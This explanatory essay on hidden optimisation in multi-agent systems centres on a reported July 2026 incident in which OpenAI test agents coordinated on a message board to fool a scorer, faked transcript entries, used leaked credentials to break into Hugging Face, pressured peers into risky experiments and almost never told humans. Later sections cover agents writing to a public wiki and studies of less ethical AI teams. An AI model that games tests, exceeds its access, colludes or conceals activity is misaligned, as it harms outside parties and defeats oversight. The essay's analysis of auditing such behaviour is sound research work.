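Researchers grouped the agents in the naming game on purpose, but OpenAI meant to keep the AI agents in a July 2026 test apart. The agents found one another, divided up the work of cheating on the test, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had told each agent only to pass its own test.

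*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the main outside account. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They had access to the agents' messages and work transcripts. The transcripts included the agents' *chains of thought*, the text that a model writes while working out what to do, so the investigators could compare what the agents did with the reasons they gave.

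### From a request for help to an attack

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent receives software with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. Under the instructions, an agent that got the flag in any other way would fail. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks and meant to isolate each one from the others. It also switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack were copies of one unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

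Many of the tasks were accidentally impossible because the flaw gave no way to reach the flag. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its own task was impossible left a request for help in a shared storage area, which became the main message board. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and by the end of 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They could have passed by submitting it, because OpenAI's scorer did not check how they had obtained it. But some had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would examine a record of their actions and fail any agent that had obtained its flag improperly. They described an agent that had already seen its flag as "poisoned", because the record would show this, and they spent days trying to fool the check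 they expected.

The search for information about the scorer led the agents to Hugging Face. On 10 July, an agent found login credentials exposed online and shared them on the board. The next day, agents got into Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others abandoned their projects to join. About 700 took part altogether. Many of the board's agents stopped running early on 12 July, and Hugging Face locked out those that remained on 13 July.

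OpenAI had seen parts of this behaviour before. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in training began leaving one another notes in May. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an improvised message board. They decided they did not need to stop the run. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reports that OpenAI apparently did not know about the attack on an outside company until Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July.

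### Division of labour

The impossible tasks gave agents with different assignments a common interest. An agent stuck on one program had little reason to care about a flaw in another, but a general way to fool the scorer would help every agent. Figures in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) support this. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

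About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived with the same task as its founder but a much larger budget, meaning that it could work for longer before it had to stop. It called itself PHASEONE[big], where the brackets replace a part of the name that OpenAI redacted. The founder sent it a file of notes on the research so far, and PHASEONE[big] then gave out hundreds of assignments. Most concerned one of three approaches:

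- replacing the programs that agents had to attack with easier versions
- altering the records of what agents had done
- interfering with the scoring itself

Agents that accepted an assignment often passed parts of it on. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that originated with PHASEONE[big].

But PHASEONE[big] sent only about 10% of the board's assignments while it was active. Its share fell from around 20% on 9 July to around 5% on 11 July. Other agents led the attack on Hugging Face and assigned volunteers to different parts of it. Removing PHASEONE[big] would probably have slowed several projects, but it probably would not have ended the collective effort.

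The agents also developed rules for working together. They could claim a job, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. One agent asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset from an account it had gained access to. Another vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the first agent dropped the idea.

The rules did not always work. One agent gave others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan before going ahead. OpenAI says some agents ignored requests to pause and blocked one another's work, and concludes that the swarm was "not a perfectly coherent intelligence".

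Wijk and colleagues found 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Over 90% of them joined it, although some may have taken part only briefly. Nearly all were copies of one model, and copies that read the same messages and face the same difficulty may well make the same choice without anyone organising them. The high turnout is therefore weaker evidence of a group-level goal than it would be if the agents were different models. At least one agent refused to join because it judged the activity malicious.

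### Experiments that endangered an agent's own score

The best evidence for a group-level goal comes from what Wijk and colleagues call *self-risking experiments*, in which an agent endangered its own result to learn something for the others. Some agents tried to disable the program they were supposed to attack, to see whether one of the group's easier versions would replace it. If no replacement appeared, the agent could not restore the original and would almost certainly fail. Others arranged for information about the scorer to reach the board after they had submitted their answers. They would have stopped running by then and could not use the information themselves, and a mistake could spoil their score.

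These experiments can separate two goals that usually lead to the same behaviour. Suppose an experiment would reduce an agent's chance of passing from 10% to 2%, but would raise the chance for each of 100 other agents from 10% to 15%. An agent that cared only about its own score would refuse, while one that cared about the total number of passes would accept, because the expected total would rise by about 4.9.

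In one case, an agent with little budget left volunteered to try something that might crash it permanently. It announced the experiment and never reported back. Over the next ten minutes, other agents concluded that it was gone and told everyone not to repeat the test, and the group changed its behaviour. The volunteer's transcript does end just after the experiment.

The work on the scorer lasted longer. An agent called 49903 proposed the idea on 9 July, and several agents close to the end of their budgets tried it. Interest then faded until PHASEONE[big] appointed other agents to take over the project and recruit more volunteers. A dozen or more agents offered one volunteer suggestions or files to help it prepare, and early on 11 July it sent back a small piece of information about how the scorer ran. Later volunteers used this to plan their own attempts.

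However, 49903, which had suggested the idea, did not go through with its own experiment. It had prepared an ambitious version but removed it minutes before submitting, because it calculated that the risk to its score was too high. So although some agents accepted a sacrifice for the others, not all of them had replaced their own objectives with the group's.

### Whether simpler explanations are enough

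Shared incentives explain much of the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues used AI agents to tag the reasons that 100 attackers gave for joining during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons per attacker.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer or information about it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
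| Exploration in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program that the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

Nearly all the agents mentioned something that might have helped with their own tasks, and only 21 mentioned helping others. The investigators did not have time to check the tags closely, but the difference is large. Most of these agents could have joined for selfish reasons.

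Shared incentives are a weaker explanation for why agents gave away discoveries that they had no use for themselves. A selfish agent could also have left the general research to others and worked only on its own task, but the investigators did not notice any agents doing this. They found only a few explicit trades, in which one agent offered help in return for help. But posting a message takes very little effort, so even a slight inclination to help would have been enough to produce most of the sharing.

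Persuasion explains some of the riskier behaviour. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and sometimes put heavy pressure on them. One agent promised to disable its program, then tried to delay doing so for two hours. Another agent told it that it was already poisoned, that the result would help hundreds of others, and that it should honour its commitment. In its reasoning, the reluctant agent mentioned a gut feeling against throwing away its remaining budget, but also fairness, and it seems to have given in. The investigators are not certain that it carried out the experiment.

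Recruiters were not responsible for all the sacrifices. Some agents volunteered on 9 July in response to an idea that anyone on the board could read, before PHASEONE[big] appointed recruiters for that project. Agents that were recruited might have been following orders, and OpenAI notes that agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents gave them. The recruiters themselves did not have to be altruistic, because they could benefit from the result while other agents took the risk.

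The possibility that the volunteers had little to lose is harder to dismiss. Many were almost out of budget or believed they were poisoned. One agent still had a very large budget when others urged it to end its run for the sake of an experiment. It hesitated, then reasoned that its "own utility" was perhaps "already near zero" and agreed. In the numerical example, this is like starting with a 0% chance of passing instead of 10%. Such an agent gives up nothing, so its decision is not evidence that it would put the group ahead of itself.

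But if an agent had nothing to lose or gain, its indifference explains why it might not refuse to run an experiment for others, but not why it would go to the trouble. The volunteers therefore seem to have had at least a weak preference for the group's success, whether they already had it or recruiters had persuaded them. To find out how strong this preference was, an investigator would have to look at agents that thought they had a good chance of passing. Wijk and colleagues did not sort the volunteers by how likely they thought they were to pass.

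OpenAI believes the behaviour began in training where it let agents delegate work to one another and communicate about a shared task, and then spread to tasks where agents were supposed to work alone. In support of this, it reports that serious forms of unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model.

That increase fits OpenAI's explanation but could have another cause. The agents that built the July message board came from a model that OpenAI had trained while an earlier board existed. If using that board helped agents to earn rewards, training could have taught the model to look for such boards even if it had never practised sanctioned teamwork. One researcher told Wijk and colleagues that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they treated messages from strangers as instructions. The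 investigators did not verify this, because what in training had caused the behaviour was outside the scope of their investigation.

Even if OpenAI is right, its explanation does not rule out a group-level goal. People also learn to cooperate in one setting and carry the habit into others. The explanation would be an alternative to a group-level goal only if the agents helped by rote, whether or not their help advanced the shared project. That they stopped offering a kind of help after the fatal experiment showed it was useless suggests they did not. A direct test would be to run a version of the model without multi-agent training on the same impossible tasks. Wijk and colleagues could not test the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

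### Three accidental disturbances

Three accidents came close to being a disturbance test on the agents, though nobody ran an actual one. The outcome to look for is the agents' progress towards a general way to pass their own test, because attacking Hugging Face was only a means to that.

The first disturbance came on 4 July, before the attack, when the agents' heavy use of the storage service crashed it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the message board that agents were using. By 8 July, agents in new runs had created another board using a different method.

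The board's return is better evidence of a common habit than of a group acting to restore its means of communication. New agents with the same training and the same impossible tasks would probably have started a board even if OpenAI had never erased the old one. The founder of the main July board did not know that other agents had started a smaller one about five hours earlier.

The second disturbance came at around 01:30 on 12 July, when a large fraction of the board's agents stopped running at the same time. Wijk and colleagues suspect some outside process ended the runs, but do not know why. All eleven agents they had identified as the most important coordinators of the Hugging Face attack were gone by early that day. Activity on the board dropped sharply.

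The group partly recovered. On 13 July, a new coordinator was directing a renewed effort to break into OpenAI's own storage service, and may also have been directing what was left of the attack on Hugging Face. After a case of mistaken identity, this agent introduced digital signatures so that others could check who had sent an order. By the end of the day, 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages, but the board was still much less active than on 11 July.

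This does not settle whether the group had a goal, because the disturbance removed workers as well as coordinators. With fewer agents, activity on the board would have fallen even if every remaining agent was as committed as before. The agents had also learned little about the scorer from Hugging Face, so a group trying to find a way to pass might sensibly have dropped the attack. A better test would be to stop only the coordinators, then check whether other agents took over their unfinished work and whether activity per agent recovered. The outside investigation did not cover anything after 13 July, but OpenAI says that agents went on to target its internal networks until 19 July, so the activity continued in some form.

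The third disturbance was much smaller but gives a clearer result. A team of agents had prepared a replacement program and put it in shared storage, where one agent owned it. The file disappeared and the owner did not respond. Another team member tested its own copy, hesitated because only the owner was supposed to make changes, and looked for an earlier case to follow. It then announced a countdown, received no veto and put its copy in place. The owner later returned and thanked it for taking over. The team restored a specific thing it had lost while the responsible member was absent, which is good evidence of steering, but only by one small team.

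"Goal" is a more natural word here than for the naming game. An observer who assumed that the board was trying to fool the scorer could have predicted that agents would pursue leads about the scorer, move to more promising projects and find substitutes for missing members. But the observer would not have predicted the ignored pauses or the agent that withdrew from its own experiment. A few accidents are also far too little evidence that the board meets the formal definition of a collective agent, which requires correct predictions under many interventions.

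The project counts as hidden optimisation because no agent's instructions asked it to find a way for every agent to pass. Reading the instructions would not have revealed the project, but a person who read the agents' reasoning would have had a good chance of noticing it, because many wrote openly about helping the "collective". None of them told a human, and in about 1,300 transcripts the investigators found only three to six agents that considered doing so.

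### The limits of the investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. During the first two, they worked with at most about 285 transcripts, which turned out to contain only around 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied a much fuller set. To check it, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and traced 93 to the exact action that posted them. They estimate that they eventually had slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

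The investigators could not read most of the transcripts themselves, because many ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that a model processes). They relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the attack, to search and summarise them. They noticed that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and warn that it may have made the agents' coordination look more impressive than it was. They saw no sign that it had lied to them, but are not confident that they would have noticed. The evidence for a group-level goal is especially vulnerable to such distortion, because much of it consists of striking episodes that the model selected.

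The agents had also faked entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. The fakes that the investigators found were obvious, small-scale tests, but more skilful ones would have been harder to detect.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. Their report gives the period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all their data came from 7 July or later. The one earlier transcript they saw already shows an agent discovering a message board and describing another agent as its coordinator. The investigation therefore cannot show how this kind of organisation first developed.

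OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, and it allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. But it removed the sizes of the agents' budgets, which readers would need to judge how much each volunteer was giving up. The investigators accepted no payment, although they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this affected some of their decisions about the text.

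Some critics argue that an investigation on these terms should not be called independent, since OpenAI set the dates, limited the scope, could redact the answers and will decide whether to invite the investigators again. These terms are a good reason not to be reassured by what the report leaves out, but a weaker reason to doubt what it does describe, since much of that is embarrassing for OpenAI. OpenAI also invited the investigators back twice after they complained of gaps in the data.

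*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, criticises OpenAI's report for adding few new details and containing essentially no verbatim reasoning from the models. OpenAI's shorter public summary quotes some of the models' reasoning, but OpenAI chose the quotations.

### A second group of agents on a German wiki

Another set of messages suggests that the July board was not unique. The website collusion.wiki documents about 18,000 posts that AI agents made on public websites, mostly on a little-used German-language wiki. The site attributes the agents to OpenAI but considers them separate from the group that attacked Hugging Face.

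The agents seem to have been working on timed research tasks, using the internet to answer a series of questions. They were supposed to read websites but not write to them. They began posting links on the wiki on 24 May and started to coordinate on a large scale on 16 June. Over the next seven days they made about 13,000 edits, sharing answers and trying to find out what the next questions would be. Many agents had questions that others had already answered, so sharing could save them a lot of time.

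While the wiki's administrator was deleting the agents' pages in alphabetical order, one agent noticed and made a backup page with a name starting with "ZZZ", so that it would last longer. This is a response to a disturbance, but it shows only that one agent wanted to preserve the information.

The evidence that the agents belonged to OpenAI is substantial but circumstantial. Many used names such as "OpenAIResearcher", and 98.5% of about 17,000 edits came from addresses belonging to Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI uses. On 21 June, visitors from addresses registered to OpenAI began viewing the pages, and the agents almost entirely stopped posting the next day. An outside customer could instead have run OpenAI's models on Azure, but the paper argues that this is unlikely because of the scale of the activity and the safeguards on OpenAI's public products.

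Even if the attribution is correct, the wiki is weaker evidence of a group-level goal than the July message board. The available evidence includes the agents' posts but not their chains of thought, so it is unclear whether an agent that shared an answer wanted to help the others or expected answers in return.

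## What the cases share, where they differ and why inspecting the parts is not enough

Seeing the reasoning behind the posts on the German wiki might have shown what those agents wanted, but inspecting the parts of a system does not always reveal the goal of the whole. Drivers can say why they chose a route, and TCP Reno's rule is public, but mathematicians still had to work out what road traffic and internet traffic optimise.

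The table compares the seven cases, with the naming game standing for the experiments on language models.

| Case | Written objectives of the parts | What the whole moved towards | What coupled the parts | Does the outcome survive disturbance? | How people found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road and internet traffic | Drivers: a short trip. Senders: a rule for speeding up and slowing down | The lowest potential on roads; the highest total utility online, which favours short connections | Shared roads and links | Yes, in the models | Mathematicians derived it from the rules |
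| Actor and critic | Critic: accurate predictions. Actor: the highest prediction | Reward | The critic's predictions and the actor's choices | Yes, if both keep learning and the actor experiments | Engineers intended it, and a proof confirmed it |
| Recommenders with an outer loop | Predicting clicks | Accuracy, apparently helped by a changed audience | Copying of the most accurate recommenders | Not tested | Researchers removed the outer loop and compared |
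| Pricing programs | Each seller's own profit | Prices well above the competitive level | Each seller's reactions to the other's prices | Usually, though untrained sellers often pass the same test | Researchers forced price cuts in simulations |
| Job adverts | Advertisers: cheap clicks. Platform: the advert with the highest total value | An audience skewed by sex | An auction for each view | Unknown for the market as a whole | Researchers bought adverts and compared their audiences |
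| Naming game | Each agent's own points | Agreement, often on a particular letter | Meetings that agents remember | Yes, unless too many agents refuse to switch | Researchers compared groups with single agents |
| OpenAI agents, July 2026 | Passing one's own test | A general way to fool the scorer | A message board | Partly, after three accidents | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and investigators then read the agents' messages and reasoning |

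In every case, the parts responded to something that other parts had changed, such as travel times, prices or messages. Nobody discovered any of the outcomes just by reading the written objectives.

### From an exact function to a disputed goal

The cases differ most in how much a stated goal predicts. The potential function predicts exactly how Braess's drivers will spread over the roads, and the one-agent model of the greenhouse is valid once both learners have settled. Treating two pricing programs as a single monopolist predicts high prices but not how the sellers divide the profit. A Llama 3.1 group's preference for M predicts little beyond the letter the group will choose.

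In advertising, the goal is in dispute because nobody has tested whether the market as a whole would restore the skew. For the July agents, the motive is in dispute because self-interest can explain much of what they did together.

The evidence is best for the cases with the simplest parts. Each driver in Braess's example follows one rule, and a mathematician can write it down and calculate its effect on the whole network. Nobody can write down the rule that a large language model follows, so researchers had to run experiments on the naming game, and those who investigated the July agents had to rely on accidents.

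### Why safe parts can make an unsafe whole

Fairness is not composable, so two advertisers that are each fair can together produce an unfair result. In 2022, the same was argued about four properties that people want AI systems to have. A system is *interpretable* if people can understand how it works, and it is a *tool* if it does its job without pursuing goals of its own. It is *aligned* if its goals match those of the people it serves, and *corrigible* if it lets them correct it or switch it off.

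An engineer may know how the voltage at a transistor's gate controls the current through it, how to wire transistors into a processor, how to write a programming language for that processor and how to use the language to train a neural network. She then understands every piece of the machinery and every connection between the pieces, but she still does not know what is going on inside the trained network. Transistors also have no aims and do not try to mislead anyone, yet engineers can build artificial agents out of them, if such agents are possible at all.

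Supervising the parts does not solve the problem. An overseer could watch every logic gate (a small circuit that performs one operation on ones and zeros) and find that each works correctly, even though the program they are running steals passwords.

Some AI safety proposals rely on people checking small pieces. For example, thousands of researchers might each interpret one circuit of a neural network, or a hard problem might be split into steps that a person can easily check. The more pieces there are, the more the result depends on how they fit together.

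Highly capable agents can be an exception to this argument. If every member of a team wants the team to behave well and can predict and coordinate with the others, each can work out which of its own actions will bring this about. In Braess's example, such drivers would minimise total travel time without a toll by letting only 500 cars use the link. This exception does not cover agents that cannot picture the whole system, and people in large organisations usually cannot.

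*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, gave the same 12 tasks to single AI models and to teams of copies of the same model. Ten tasks asked for business advice in situations where American regulators had accused real companies of breaking the law. The other two were programming tasks. In one, the program had to recommend news articles that would get many views, and false articles tended to get more views.

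Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 did better on the business goals than single copies but worse on ethics. Managers split up the work, and agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did not consider the ethical problems that agents with broader roles noticed. Some of the agents that raised objections then stopped receiving their colleagues' emails. Someone who tested one of those objectors alone would have found a well-behaved agent.

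The researchers repeated the tasks with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. The figures below show how much lower teams scored than single agents on an ethics scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Business advice | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Deciding which patients to treat for sepsis | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| Recommending news | 0.142 | 0.142 |

The first two rows fit the idea that better agents can keep a team on course. They do not show that the newer model succeeded by picturing the whole team, because it may just have had better safety training. On the news task, Opus 4.5 was more careful than its predecessor both alone and in teams, but the gap between the two settings was the same for both models.

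Another AI model graded the business proposals, which might have biased the scores. However, people who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their origin also judged the teams' work less ethical, with average scores of 0.38 for teams and 0.72 for single agents. The gap did not appear consistently in two OpenAI models. One scored poorly on ethics even when working alone, and the other had trouble sending emails in the right format.

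*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) reviews several studies of this kind and notes that none established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. The studies therefore show that good behaviour may not carry over from one agent to a team, but they do not show that a team of perfectly aligned agents would behave badly. The teams were also not examples of hidden optimisation, since their instructions included the business goals.

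A team can also become dangerous without any change in how its members behave. Suppose one program can read patients' records but not send messages, and another can send messages but not read records. Neither can leak a record alone, but together they can. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves a general version of this and acknowledges that security researchers have studied similar problems for decades. The proof concerns what a group can do, so it does not explain why a group would pursue a particular goal.

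How a group's members are arranged can matter as much as who they are. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports large differences in a group's results when only the order of its members changed, although all had instructions to follow the same standards.

### Designs that do compose

One reply is that engineers can choose parts and connections that combine safely. People already build very complicated systems that they understand well enough to repair. For example, an engineer who knows how a transistor works can treat it as a switch and design a computer's memory without thinking about electrons. On this view, getting from safe parts to a safe whole is mainly a large engineering project.

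Sceptics doubt that anyone understands such systems well enough to give firm guarantees. A system that nobody can interpret may also be as powerful as an interpretable one and much easier to build, which would give it a commercial advantage.

Another reply is that engineers can connect many parts before anything unexpected happens if the interfaces are simple, meaning that each part can influence the others in only a few well-understood ways. Road tolls, context swapping and choosing an advertiser at random take a similar approach, since they leave the parts as selfish as before and change only how the parts affect one another.

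Interfaces between people or language models are harder to keep clean because they usually consist of ordinary language. A customer may fail to explain what she wants even when she and the builder agree on what every word means. The managers in the experiment by Shen and colleagues similarly left the ethical limits out of the pieces when they divided up a task.

Engineers sometimes write interfaces as contracts, in which each part guarantees certain behaviour as long as its surroundings meet certain conditions. Spera notes that this method checks a fixed arrangement of parts against a property specified in advance. With hidden optimisation, both the arrangement and the property may be unknown beforehand. Engineers cannot write a contract against an outcome that nobody has thought of, and OpenAI did not know in advance that its agents would be connected. *Worse Together* (2026) makes the related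 point that remedies such as appointing a team leader may be unavailable when a system of agents arises on its own.

### One behaviour, opposite goals

An investigator who can watch the whole system still has to infer its goal from its behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this is impossible without further assumptions. They were writing about how a machine might learn what a person wants, but the same problem applies to a group of programs.

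An agent's behaviour depends on its reward, meaning how much it values each outcome, and on its *planner*, the rule that turns the reward into choices. Suppose two shops use pricing programs that charge $10, and that go back to $10 the next day whenever someone forces the price down to $6 for a day. If an investigator treats the pair as one agent, at least three explanations fit this behaviour.

| Supposed goal | Reward for $10 | Reward for $6 | Supposed planner | Price charged |
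|---|---|---|---|---|
| High prices | 1 | 0 | Picks the price with the higher reward | $10 |
| Low prices | −1 | 0 | Picks the price with the lower reward | $10 |
| None | 0 | 0 | Picks $10 whatever the rewards are | $10 |

The pair passes the disturbance test under all three. Watching it longer would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation.

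Choosing the simplest explanation will probably not lead to a realistic account of a person, with particular wishes and weaknesses. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can generate an explanation. In any reasonable programming language, adding a couple of minus signs turns a program for the first row into one for the second. The third row needs little more than a description of the behaviour, which every explanation has to produce anyway. The realistic account is probably longer than these absurd ones, although the researchers argue for this without proving it.

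They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People must already share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want and when others are being foolish.

Engineers can dismiss the low-price explanation for a single program because they know its written objective and the learning method that pursues it. They cannot dismiss it this way for a pair of programs, because nobody wrote an objective for the pair or trained it as a unit. The dispute about Q-learning sellers involves a similar uncertainty, because high prices would return after a forced cut whether the sellers were enforcing them skilfully or experimenting too little. Installing better programs in the shops could distinguish the two explanations, since better enforcers would keep prices high while better explorers would start to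 undercut each other.

### How far interventions help

Interventions rule out some explanations that observation cannot. Suppose the investigator changes customers' demand so that the two shops together earn most at $6. If the programs switch to $6, they were not simply fixed on $10. A critic could still say that they follow a longer rule, "charge $10 in the old market and $6 in the new one", but could add the $6 part only after seeing the result. Someone who thought the pair was maximising combined profit could have predicted the switch.

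The reversed explanation also fits the result of this experiment. A pair whose goal was the lowest profit, but which always chose the worst action for that goal, would also switch to $6, and it would still behave like a profit-seeking pair after any other change. To prove that their procedure correctly identifies agents and their goals, Kenton and colleagues assume that every agent does what is best for its goal in every situation, which rules out the reversed explanation. Interventions therefore show what a system responds to, but we can tell whether the system is seeking or avoiding that thing only if we assume it is competent.

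The result also depends on which variables the investigator includes. If she left the reward out of the one-agent model of the greenhouse, the procedure would label the temperature as the goal.

An omission like this can hide an incentive. Everitt and his co-authors proposed rewarding a recommender for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for real clicks. They concluded from their diagram that the recommender would have no incentive to change users' opinions. Kenton and colleagues reply that this depends on where the model came from. If engineers trained it on records of how past users reacted to recommendations, a change in how people react would change the model's predictions, and the recommender would adapt, so it would be influencing users in a goal-directed way. The original diagram fits both cases because it does not show where the model came from.

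### Agency and the choice of frame

Some researchers go further and deny that a system has or lacks agency in itself. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that the answer always depends on a *reference frame*, a set of choices that the observer makes about:

- where the system ends and its surroundings begin
- which variables to use when working out what caused its actions
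- what distinguishes a meaningful goal from a trivial one
- which changes in its behaviour count as adapting

Without the third choice, almost anything would count as having a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.

In the advertising case, an investigator who draws the boundary around one employer's advert finds a side effect, while one who draws it around all the bidders may find a market that restores the skew. The pricing case depends on what counts as adapting. A Q-learning seller that has stopped learning still adapts in the sense that it changes its price when its rival does. It does not adapt in the sense used in the theorem that rules out collective agency among parts with fixed policies, because it always responds to the same pair of prices in the same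 way.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work. They also call the observer's choices arbitrary, though they mention predictive power as one possible basis for choosing. "Arbitrary" seems too strong, because some frames lead to better predictions than others.

Evidence can settle some disagreements even when the answer depends on the frame. Two investigators may disagree about whether the advertising market has a goal because they have drawn different boundaries. Once they agree on a boundary, they can find out whether other retailers would take the place of one that stopped bidding to show ads to women.

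### Goals that disappear in isolation

Testing each part separately can remove the behaviour an investigator is looking for. A single Llama 3.1 agent with no history showed no preference for M, and trained pricing programs charged much less against simple programs than against their training partners. An employer with no rival bidders would lose no auctions to show its ads to women. A July agent without a message board might still have tried to cheat, but it could not have shared the work with a thousand others.

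These parts behave as they do because of what other parts do. When researchers tested them alone, the cause of that behaviour was absent rather than hidden. A mesa-optimiser, by contrast, still has its goal when it is tested alone.

Examining the parts together is necessary but may not be enough. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) warns that parts may form feedback loops, become active only under certain conditions, or have effects that build up over repeated use. An audit of the separate parts can miss these behaviours, and so can an audit of the whole application that ignores how the parts interact. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers new group goals a particular concern in open environments, where agents stay for a long time, develop norms and change surroundings that respond to them.

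The outcome can also depend on which agents interact and how many there are. Q-learning sellers lost most of their extra profit when researchers gave them new partners, and some naming-game groups settled reliably on one word only above a certain size. A test with the wrong partners or too few agents could therefore make a harmful system look harmless.

Testing the parts separately is still useful for comparison. If an outcome disappears when the investigator separates the parts and returns when she reconnects them, it probably depends on the coupling. If the outcome remains after she separates them, at least part of the cause lies inside the parts.

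An investigator cannot make up for these problems by testing everything. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, consider a checker that can see how an agent responds in any situation but cannot read its code. If an agent remembers its last six observations, each a digit from 0 to 9, the proof shows that it can pass through 1,000,005 different situations before repeating one. A checker that skips even one of these could miss an agent that is dangerous only in that situation. Reading the code would help with some agents, but the paper also shows that no fast method is likely to work for all of them.

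This is a worst case, and it is no evidence that ordinary agents conceal a danger in one situation out of a million. But the number of possible situations multiplies when agents are connected. Ten agents with 1,000 possible states each have 10³⁰ possible combinations. An investigator can try only a tiny fraction of these, so she needs some idea of what the whole system might be pursuing before deciding what to disturb.

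## Auditing the whole system

An *audit* is a structured examination, by insiders or outsiders, of whether a system does what it is claimed to do. Most audits of AI examine a model or a finished product. Both kinds can miss a goal that arises from the interaction between components.

### What current audits miss

*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* gives the hypothetical example of a mental health support chatbot for a company's staff. An employee writes that he feels overwhelmed. A database adds his recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and a third-party service classifies the case as a crisis. This activates a crisis plan, and a language model writes a reply based on it. The employee's stress was temporary, but it leads to a formal report.

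Each component may have worked as its maker intended. An auditor testing only the language model would never see the crisis plan, because someone else added it and it activates only after a positive classification. Testing the whole chatbot might reveal the report but not its cause. If the reply upset the employee further and his next message went through the same steps, the components would also form a feedback loop, which a single-message test would miss.

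The companies involved usually can't fill this gap, because each sees only the components it controls. Publishing the language model's weights would not show how the database or the classifier works. Agents that choose their own tools make auditing even harder, since the list of components can change from one task to the next.

The paper relies on argument and a brief survey of existing audits, so it does not show how often such failures occur. It also has little on components that adapt to one another's results, for which the auditor needs the disturbance test.

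### Five steps and an invented example

An audit for hidden optimisation can proceed in five steps:

1. Map the components, their written objectives and every channel through which one can affect another.
2. Run the components together until the slowest loop has had time to act.
3. Disturb or replace one part at a time, and watch whether the outcome returns.
4. Predict the system's reactions by treating it as one agent and then as many, and compare both sets of predictions with the results.
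5. Record evidence about the group as well as about each component.

In this invented example, a broadband company handles 1,000 customer chats a day with a support agent, a language model that follows written instructions. Of these chats, 700 are about simple problems and 300 are about disputed bills. Few customers fill in the satisfaction survey, so a second model, the quality grader, predicts how many stars out of five each customer would give. It grades only finished chats. Every day, a prompt optimiser tries ten versions of the agent's instructions, keeps the version with the highest average grade and writes nine variations of it for the next day.

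| Component | Written objective | What it responds to | When it adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support agent | Solve the customer's problem | Its instructions and the customer's messages | Within each chat |
| Quality grader | Predict survey ratings accurately | Surveys from customers who finished | Weekly |
| Prompt optimiser | Raise the average grade | Grades of finished chats | Daily |

The optimiser is an outer loop because it selects instructions by their results. The auditor should also look for slower loops that involve people, such as a manager renewing the contract of whichever supplier has the best ratings.

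Shared files belong on the map too. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies work in one digital environment. One agent invented a list of 93 contacts, and another created an empty file whose name suggested it held the list. Four agents took the file as proof that the list existed and spent four days searching for it, even though people repeatedly told them there was no list.

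**Running the parts together.** On the first day, every broadband customer finishes the chat. Over the next six weeks, the optimiser keeps selecting instructions that make the agent collect more details before it discusses a bill. By the end, 80% of customers with disputed bills give up partway.

| | First day | After six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Finished chats about simple problems | 700 | 700 |
| Finished chats about disputed bills | 300 | 60 |
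| Average rating of finished chats | 4.12 | 4.47 |
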